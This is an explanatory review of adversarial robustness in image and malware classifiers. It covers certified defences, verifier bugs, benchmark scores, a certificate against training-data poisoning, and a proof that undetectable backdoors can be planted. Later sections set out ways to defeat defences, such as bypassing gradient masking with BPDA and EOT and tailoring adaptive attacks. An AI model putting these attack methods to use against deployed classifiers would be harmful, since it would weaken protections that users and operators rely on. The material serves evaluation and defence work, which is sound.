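These radii allow only small changes when the change is spread across a whole image. An ℓ2 change of 0.64 can move one pixel value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, but spread evenly over the 150,000 pixel values in a 224 by 224 photograph, it moves each by less than half a step. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the same photograph permits an ℓ2 change of about 12, nearly 20 times the certified radius.

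### Proofs from the network's own weights

Another approach limits how fast the score can change as the input changes. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L × d. With two categories, no ℓ2 change smaller than |score|/L can change the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, notes that when L is known, a certificate requires one forward pass, compared with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used.

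A useful Lipschitz constant L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. If twenty layers can each double a distance, the product is about a million, even if no actual change to the input is doubled at every layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks from operations that never stretch distances, such as rotations and shifts of the image, so every layer's constant is 1 and so is the product. The paper scales this design to two billion weights.

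*Bound propagation* instead tracks the full range of perturbations within the budget through the network. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the verifier replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it could take. Suppose a spam filter has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both 0.50 for one message, and the budget is ε = 0.10. The filter computes a = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and b = max(x₂ − x₁, 0). Its score is 0.3 − a − b, and a positive score means spam.

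1. Each input lies between 0.40 and 0.60, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −0.20 and +0.20.
2. Hence a and b each lie between 0 and 0.20.
3. The score is at least 0.3 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.10.

The lower limit is negative, so the proof fails. The filter is still robust here because a and b can't both be positive, but the interval method misses this because it bounds them separately. *Branch and bound* accounts for it by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then b is zero and the score is at least 0.10. If x₂ is larger, then a is zero and the same limit holds. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

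A large network contains many thousands of such operations, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially with their number, which is why De Palma's verifier ran out of time. α,β-CROWN won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It combines branch and bound with tighter limits, which follow sloping lines instead of fixed intervals.

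Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst example an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified training* lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by bound propagation. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, training works better with the loosest bounds than with tighter ones, apparently because they make the loss smoother and easier to minimise. The best current methods combine interval bounds with adversarial examples.

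### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has a bug. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by planting hidden adversarial examples, since a verifier that certifies an input with a known adversarial example must contain a bug. Three of the four verifiers they tried made false claims: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

The first two verifiers shared a library that mishandled average pooling, which slides a window over an image and averages the values inside. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. On one network, α,β-CROWN wrongly certified all nine inputs with planted errors in one of its two settings. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou wrongly certified 19 of 20 such inputs on two vision transformers, a newer type of image network,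 and its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside solver. The verifiers made no false claims on most of the other networks. These results show that a well-regarded verifier can be wrong, but the networks are tiny and the data synthetic, so the counts don't measure how often verifiers err in practice.

The contest discourages such mistakes by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. A subtler problem, noted by Ladner and colleagues, is that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers. An input close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get different labels on different machines.

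### Current certified accuracies

The table gives recent figures. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and SortNet is a network designed to be 1-Lipschitz.

| Dataset | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Certified training | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certified training | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
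| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified training | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues |

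Smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet photographs as LipNeXt at the same radius, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and computing them takes thousands of passes through the network. A developer who required proof of 60% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would have to reject both CIFAR-10 classifiers, because neither classifies even 60% of the unaltered images correctly.

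### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Certified networks lose a lot of accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and adversarially trained networks lose some. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that part of this loss can be unavoidable, and they prove it for an artificial dataset.

Each input in that dataset has a label of +1 or −1. Suppose one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and lean towards the label by just 0.03 on average. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages them is therefore more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature.

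An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from leaning 0.03 towards the label to leaning 0.03 away from it, which makes the averaging classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. Flipping the strong feature would take a change of 2, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate under this attack.

A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid this limit. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier's clean error rate is δ, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p). At 99% clean accuracy and p = 0.95, that is 0.01 × 19, or 19%. The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in most of them. The attacker creates the same contradiction in the other 95%, where the classifier also follows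 the weak features in most cases and is therefore wrong.

The proof assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, and weak features that overlap so much between classes that a perturbation within the budget can make one class look like the other. The limit would disappear if the strong feature were always right (p = 1).

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images don't fit these assumptions. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels and found that the closest pair in CIFAR-10's training set is about 0.21 apart, while the usual test budget is 0.031. If all images of different classes are more than 2r apart, an image changed by up to r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.1, over three times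 the budget. They attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods and to poor generalisation from limited data.

This shows that a classifier with both properties could exist, but not how to train one. The ideal classifier is defined using every possible image of each class, while a real one is trained on a sample. A gap between classes in the sample doesn't guarantee the same gap in future images. The argument may also apply less well to security data, where attackers deliberately make malicious inputs resemble legitimate ones. A phishing address and a genuine one can have nearly the same features, which is closer to the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues.

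Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, finds a similar tension between accuracy and robustness in the design of the network's final layer. The usual final layer is very sensitive to small differences in the earlier layers' output, which helps it separate similar classes but also amplifies an attacker's changes. A layer that compares distances to a typical example of each class is less sensitive, and is more robust but less accurate. Because this result concerns one design choice, it can't establish whether the tension comes from the data.

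### A certificate against poisoning

Every certificate so far takes the trained weights as given, so none of them limits what poisoned training data can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify the training process itself. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example's own content.
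2. Train a separate classifier on each group, with all random choices fixed in advance.
3. Label new inputs by majority vote.

Each added poisoned example goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 150 of 210 classifiers label a file "malicious" and 60 label it "harmless". In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "malicious" to "harmless" and narrows the gap of 90 by two, so 45 examples produce a tie at 105 votes each. Adding up to 44 poisoned examples therefore cannot change the label, nor can adding 45 if ties go to "malicious". Altering an existing example can change two votes, because it removes the old version from one group and may add the new one to another.

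The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, and it covers both backdoor and targeted attacks. It is weaker on harder tasks, because each classifier sees only 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added examples, but on CIFAR-10 the same guarantee covered only nine, in a training set of 50,000. An attacker who can submit thousands of files to a malware feed could easily exceed that number. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead extends the smoothing argument to attackers who change training labels.

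### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove that when a buyer outsources training to a dishonest contractor, it can be impossible to detect a backdoor by inspecting the finished classifier. They give two kinds of construction for such backdoors.

The first backdoor hides a digital signature check inside the classifier. The contractor holds a secret key and can sign any input by changing it slightly. When an input carries a valid signature, the classifier gives the label the contractor wants. For a buyer who can only submit inputs and see outputs, finding even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from one without the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. This assumes that secure signatures exist, which is true if there are *one-way functions*, which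 are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A buyer who can read the weights may be able to spot the signature check.

The second kind stays hidden even from a buyer who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to classifiers that fit a linear rule to randomly drawn features. The contractor uses the right data and the right algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution. No efficient test can tell the resulting classifier from one trained honestly if a problem called *continuous learning with errors* is hard. Cryptographers have linked its hardness to that of problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which they believe to be hard. A version for a simple neural network with one hidden layer relies on the assumed hardness of a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis. None of these hardness assumptions has been proved.

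The result also limits certification. A backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example. An efficient verifier that certified the robust classifier would have to reject the backdoored one, which would distinguish the two, and the theorem rules that out. Smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies a new classifier rather than the one the contractor delivered.

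The theorem shows that a dishonest contractor who controls the whole training process can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test detects. A typical poisoner controls only some of the training data, and the theorem doesn't establish that a backdoor planted this way, such as by stamping a white square on training images, is also undetectable. Experiments are needed to determine whether detectors catch such backdoors.

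### From a stated budget to a deployed classifier

A certificate covers only the changes within its budget. Even a proof for the largest budget in Rajhans and Khawarey's test would not cover a phisher flipping a single yes-or-no feature. For the same reason, a classifier with high certified accuracy could still contain a backdoor. MNIST classifiers reach 94% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.3, but a trigger that places a white square on a black background changes some pixels by 1.0, the full range.

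Certificates also concern a prediction's stability, not its correctness. On a test set, the tester knows the right labels and counts a certified prediction only if it is correct. In use, a smoothed or Lipschitz classifier can still certify predictions on new inputs, but the certificate shows only that a small change to the input wouldn't alter the predicted label. If the classifier labels a new kind of malware as harmless, it may certify that label with a large radius.

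A certificate for an image or a file applies only to the set of weights it was computed for. Retraining the classifier on new data changes the weights, so someone has to run the verifier again before each release.

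## Benchmark studies: what a robustness score measures

A developer who tests only one classifier can't tell whether 60% robust accuracy is good or poor. A benchmark fixes the test images, the norm, the budget and the attacks, so developers can compare scores from different teams. The best known is RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that started in 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 defended models in RobustBench's four rankings for norm-bounded attacks. Of these, 98 are in the main ranking, which uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

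### How RobustBench ranks models

Each score starts with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or on 5,000 images from ImageNet. Because AutoAttack works badly on some kinds of defence, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, accept only classifiers that meet three conditions: their gradients are not generally zero, they always give the same output for the same input, and they do not run an optimisation loop while labelling. They argue that defences which break these rules usually just make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules also exclude randomised smoothing because it adds random noise, although they accept that its guarantees are real.

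Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a model listed on RobustBench. The benchmark then ranks the model by its "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation.

This rule decides first place on CIFAR-10. One model uses MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the add-on lowers that score to 73.10%. The model therefore ranks second, behind the same network without MeanSparse, which scores 73.71%. Bunzel's July 2026 paper still names the 75.28% model as the most robust because it uses only the AutoAttack figures. Talluri gave 70.69% as the state of the art in April 2026, but the model with that score now ranks fifth.

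### The best current scores

The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024. A later paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reports higher AutoAttack scores for a model that the leaderboard doesn't list. In the table, WideResNets are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like CIFAR-10's, sorted into 100 categories.

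| Dataset | Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
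| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | Croce and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores aren't comparable, because the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large and the classifier must choose among 1,000 categories instead of ten. Models within the same ranking can be compared fairly, but the gaps between their scores can be tiny. The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 images.

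The choice of images can move a score by more than that. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed model on the ImageNet leaderboard scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on 1,000 randomly drawn images. The leaderboard lists the same model at 59.56%. With a sample of 1,000, chance alone could produce a gap of about this size.

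Robustness scores on CIFAR-10 have improved slowly. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy scores 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04%, and no listed model passed 70% until 2023. Of the 98 defended models, 33 would meet a pass mark of 60%.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the remaining gap comes from too little computation. They built the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, but they mainly wanted to know how far its method could go.

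They used adversarial training on WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, with 5 million to 100 million synthetic images each. Image generators of varying quality supplied the images. They then fitted the loss, which mixes errors on clean and on attacked images, to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. For one of the better generators the fitted E was 0.56, and for a hypothetical perfect one it was 0.48.

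A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. As the computation budget grows, the lowest loss for each budget comes from increasing the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, that means a network about 3 times larger and about 3.3 times as many images.

By this rule, the earlier record holder, with 267 million weights, was too big for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights and scored 71.59%, compared with the earlier record of 70.69%. Their record run used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ operations, and reached 73.71%.

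When extrapolated, the curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited, perfect training images. Matching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times the computation of the record run. That would keep 25,000 high-end graphics processors running for about 3,000 years.

An extrapolation that long is fragile. The formula predicted the loss well in the training runs that Bartoldson and colleagues could carry out, but those runs all used WideResNets and images 32 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues have since shown that the choice of network also affects the score. Their smaller transformer, with a third as many weights as the 267-million-weight WideResNet, scored 71.31% after 2,000 rounds of training. A larger transformer trained for 10,000 rounds reached 74.97%. This is about 1.3 points above the leaderboard's best score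 but 15 points below the predicted plateau, so it doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

### Why people score only about 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the test itself could have caused the plateau. AutoAttack had produced 2,629 altered images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled these images, as did GPT-4, a language model that can process images.

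On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. Their overall accuracy would be 90.46% if they also correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

Many of the errors were reasonable, because the altered image no longer matched its label. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some were a blur, and in 39% of the invalid images the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category, because the attack had changed the image into something recognisable from that category. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

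The study is small, and the labellers knew its purpose. They also saw only images crafted to fool one network, so an attack aimed at people might have lowered their scores further. But these limitations do not easily explain the 727 images in which people could not reliably find the labelled object. A classifier that agreed with people on every altered image would be marked wrong on all 727 and score at most about 93% on the standard benchmark, so a higher score requires giving some images labels that people reject.

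This limits what we can conclude from Yang and colleagues' argument that the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Their ideal classifier keeps the original label everywhere within the perturbation budget, even on a picture of a horse that no longer looks like a horse to people. RobustBench's published scores still count all 10,000 images.

### Other budgets and other norms

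The ranking of defences by robustness can change with the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used AutoAttack to re-rank defences at budgets other than those RobustBench uses and found that nearly every defence changed place. With the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five positions. With the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two.

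They propose measuring the whole robustness curve with a set of minimum-norm attacks, keeping the smallest change that any attack finds for each image. If one attack needs changes of 0.02 and 0.05 to fool the model on two images, and another needs 0.04 and 0.03, the combined result is 0.02 and 0.03. To build the set, they repeatedly give more passes through the model to whichever attack improves the result most per pass. With 4,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 set did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13 defences held back for testing. The ℓ∞ sets did so on up to 10.

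They then rank each defence by how far its curve falls below the best result that any tested model achieves at each budget. This avoids choosing a single budget, but the ranking depends on which models are compared and how wide a range of budgets it covers. It also gives weight to large budgets, where more of the altered images are likely to be invalid. For a developer with a particular attacker in mind, the curve is more useful than any ranking made from it.

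RobustBench's rankings for norm-bounded attacks use only the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, which suit small changes spread over many pixels. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model can withstand such changes and still be weak against sparse ones (large changes to a few pixels), which the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms measure better.

In an example with no attacker, Croce and colleagues added heavy simulated fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they say helps on average over many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, but the result is still relevant to a developer who expects fog.

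Robust accuracy also counts an image as lost if a single adversarial example exists, however rare such examples are. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) instead measures how hard it is to find a successful change when the attacker may search only in certain directions. It reports differences between leading robust models that robust accuracy doesn't reveal, and it shows that data augmentation, which means training on varied copies of each image, made adversarial examples harder to find without raising robust accuracy. This difficulty matters most when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model and a limited number of queries, because an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient to even a rare adversarial example.

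### Several attacks at once

Attackers can choose their method, so a developer needs to know the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every likely attack. This share is the *union accuracy*, and a developer can't calculate it from separate scores for each attack.

Suppose a classifier has 60% accuracy against attack A, 50% against attack B and 30% against attack C. The average is about 47%. The union accuracy is at most 30%, because an input that withstands all three must withstand C. It can also be zero, as a test with ten images shows:

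- Images 1 to 6 withstand attack A.
- Images 6 to 10 withstand attack B.
- Images 1 to 3 withstand attack C.

Only image 6 withstands both A and B, and it falls to C. An attacker who can try all three methods breaks every image.

The union accuracy is at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. Here the failure rates are 40%, 50% and 70%, which add up to 160%, so it is possible that no image survives all three attacks. For accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85%, the failure rates add up to 30%, and the union accuracy is between 70% and 85%. Separate scores therefore give a useful lower bound on union accuracy when they are all high, but little or no information about it when they are middling.

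In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measured this on a larger scale by testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Defences had improved on average across the attacks, but against the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can make a fixed classifier mislabel every image, while a classifier that picks one of ten labels at random is still right 10% of the time. The result depends on which attacks and strengths are included, since adding one very strong attack can push every model's worst-case accuracy towards zero. It is good evidence that robustness to one type of attack doesn't carry over to all the others, but weaker evidence about any particular attacker.

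### Attacks the developers did not plan for

Developers usually train and test a classifier against the same kind of change. Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark to test classifiers against changes they weren't trained on. It has 18 new attacks on ImageNet classifiers that aren't limited to a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, such as adding simulated snow or warping the picture. The attacker optimises the snow or the warp to cause an error, so these attacks are harsher than natural bad weather. Several training techniques improved robustness to attacks that the models hadn't trained on, so a developer can prepare to some extent for attacks nobody has described yet.

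In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) modified FGSM, a one-step attack, by slightly transforming the perturbation before adding it to the image. Models that withstood ordinary FGSM, and that other researchers considered robust to AutoAttack, failed against this variant.

How much this undermines the benchmark depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. Moving a pattern a few pixels sideways leaves its ℓ∞ norm unchanged. If the altered images stay within the budget, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that an attack using little compute found, and the published scores are too high. If they exceed it, the scores remain valid, but the models are vulnerable to perturbations that the benchmark never tested. Amerehi and Healy suggest both that the scores are inflated and that defences generalise poorly beyond their threat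 model.

### Do robust models see what people see?

Reznik and colleagues examined whether networks that small changes no longer fool use the same features as people do. They tested four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255.

They used an image generator to create pictures that two of the networks labeled differently. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. A search program adjusted the generator's input until each network gave its own label with high confidence. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

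A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85% to 87% of the time. The networks the pictures targeted matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

Part of that result follows from the design. The two networks always give different answers and the person must pick one of them, so exactly one network matches the person's choice each time and the four scores have to average about 50%. One network could still have matched people's choices far more often than the others, but none did.

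The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models on RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people an average of 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3%. Among the 17, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

These results are consistent with the models' robustness scores. Adversarial training holds the label constant in a small region around each training image, but the generated pictures lie outside those regions, where the training doesn't directly constrain the label. A high robustness score is therefore not evidence that a classifier will label strange inputs sensibly.

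### The dispute over small budgets

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the value of small-norm tests altogether in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes too small to notice, and found few convincing cases. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can send any message that gets past the filter and that people can read, however much it differs from earlier ones.

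An attacker who is free to choose the input may not need to perturb anything. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench mislabels 6.3% of unaltered test images, so the attacker can try unaltered images until the network mislabels one, then reuse it. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

The usual reply is that a small-norm failure is a defect no matter who the attacker is, or whether there is one. If a change nobody can see makes a classifier label a kitten as a dog, the classifier is relying on something other than what makes the picture a kitten. Carlini and colleagues list reasons to run such tests apart from security, including to measure worst-case behaviour and progress towards human abilities. RobustBench adds that researchers have found small-norm robustness useful for transfer learning, where developers adapt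 a trained network to a new task, and for making a network's decisions easier to interpret.

The reply justifies running the test, but not treating the score as a measure of security. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a classifier that fails within a small budget will also fail against the stronger attacker. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject an image classifier that will face attackers. A high score is a poor reason to trust it, because the stronger attacker has options that the test never tried.

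A failure on a perturbed image isn't always a defect in the classifier, because the perturbation can change the image enough that people no longer agree with its label. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this can happen to roughly 7% of CIFAR-10 test images.

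## Re-evaluation studies: scores inflated by weak attacks

The robust accuracies in benchmark rankings are upper limits, and since 2018 several teams have tested how loose those limits are. They run stronger attacks on other researchers' published defences, within the same perturbation budget, and record how far robust accuracy falls. It has nearly always fallen, in some cases from over 60% to zero. A common cause of the inflated scores is gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead an attack to them.

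### How a rounding step hides the gradient

Suppose a spam filter rounds its two inputs to the nearest tenth and then computes

score = 2r₁ − r₂ − 0.4

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rounded inputs, and a score above zero means spam. One message has inputs of 0.52 and 0.48. Both round to 0.5, so the score is 0.1 and the filter labels the message spam. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.08.

A gradient attack makes no progress because the slope of the score is zero for both inputs. For example, moving the first input from 0.52 to 0.521 leaves r₁ at 0.5 and the score at 0.1. FGSM and PGD move each input according to the sign of its slope, and the sign of zero is zero, so neither attack moves the inputs. Unless a random start happens to land on an adversarial example, the tester records the message as robust.

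The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the slopes, as if rounding returned its input unchanged. The slopes are then 2 and −1. To lower the score, the attacker lowers the first input to 0.44 and raises the second to 0.56. These round to 0.4 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the message passes as legitimate.

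Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a defence puts a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, then the slope of g is roughly 1 and

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them. The attack also has to keep the real preprocessing when it computes the score. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

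They describe three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

- Rounding and similar operations leave no useful slope. BPDA supplies an approximate one.
- Random changes to the input make the gradient different each time. The attacker averages it over many random draws, a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT).
- Very long chains of computation can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or blow it up. The attacker can use BPDA here as well, or rewrite the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients behave.

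### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, under the threat models in the original papers.

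One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%, so adding the encoding made the classifier less robust. The developers had trained it on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it did not learn to withstand a stronger one.

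Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack that accounted for many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to run such an attack, which reduced accuracy to zero.

The two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training. One was weak, with 15% robust accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget. The other, the network of Mądry and colleagues, has been a standard target for new attacks for years, and its robust accuracy has fallen only from 47% to 44%. That record is better evidence of robustness than a single test, however careful.

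Researchers responded by testing their own defences harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to cover different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. But they reported on every defence they picked, and most added no robustness.

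One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are largest, so the loss jumps, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The developers intended this to stop gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and after 100 steps robust accuracy was 0.16%. AutoAttack left a network with this defence at 18.5%. The two networks may not have been identical, but the gap gives an idea of how much further an adaptive attack can lower robust accuracy.

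Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and rejecting the image if its category scores shift in an unusual way. In the developers' tests it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD pushes the classifier to abnormally high confidence, which the detector flags, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category. The detector caught 10–17% of these. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, which is below its false alarm rate on ordinary images. The developers had averaged over noise too, but their attack maximised the usual loss and so still produced overconfident examples.

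No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that people have to tailor them to each defence.

### AutoAttack's re-test of published models

A fixed set of attacks can still expose inflated scores. When they introduced AutoAttack in 2020, Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models that always gave the same output for the same input, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers had reported. The drop was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. The remaining model's result was within 0.03 points of its published score, which its developers had measured with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. AutoAttack also produced lower scores for all nine results on randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

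Most of the drops were modest, with a median of 4 points among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. But some of the largest were among the models that had looked best. The two highest published scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, well below the score of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. A buyer who chose the model with the highest published score would have got a poor one. This is to be expected when errors vary in size, because a badly inflated score is more likely to rank first.

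The re-test also shows that a respectable attack, used alone, can greatly overestimate robustness. A network with 93.5% clean accuracy scored 89.5% under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR, which uses a loss that doesn't flatten when the network's scores are overconfident.

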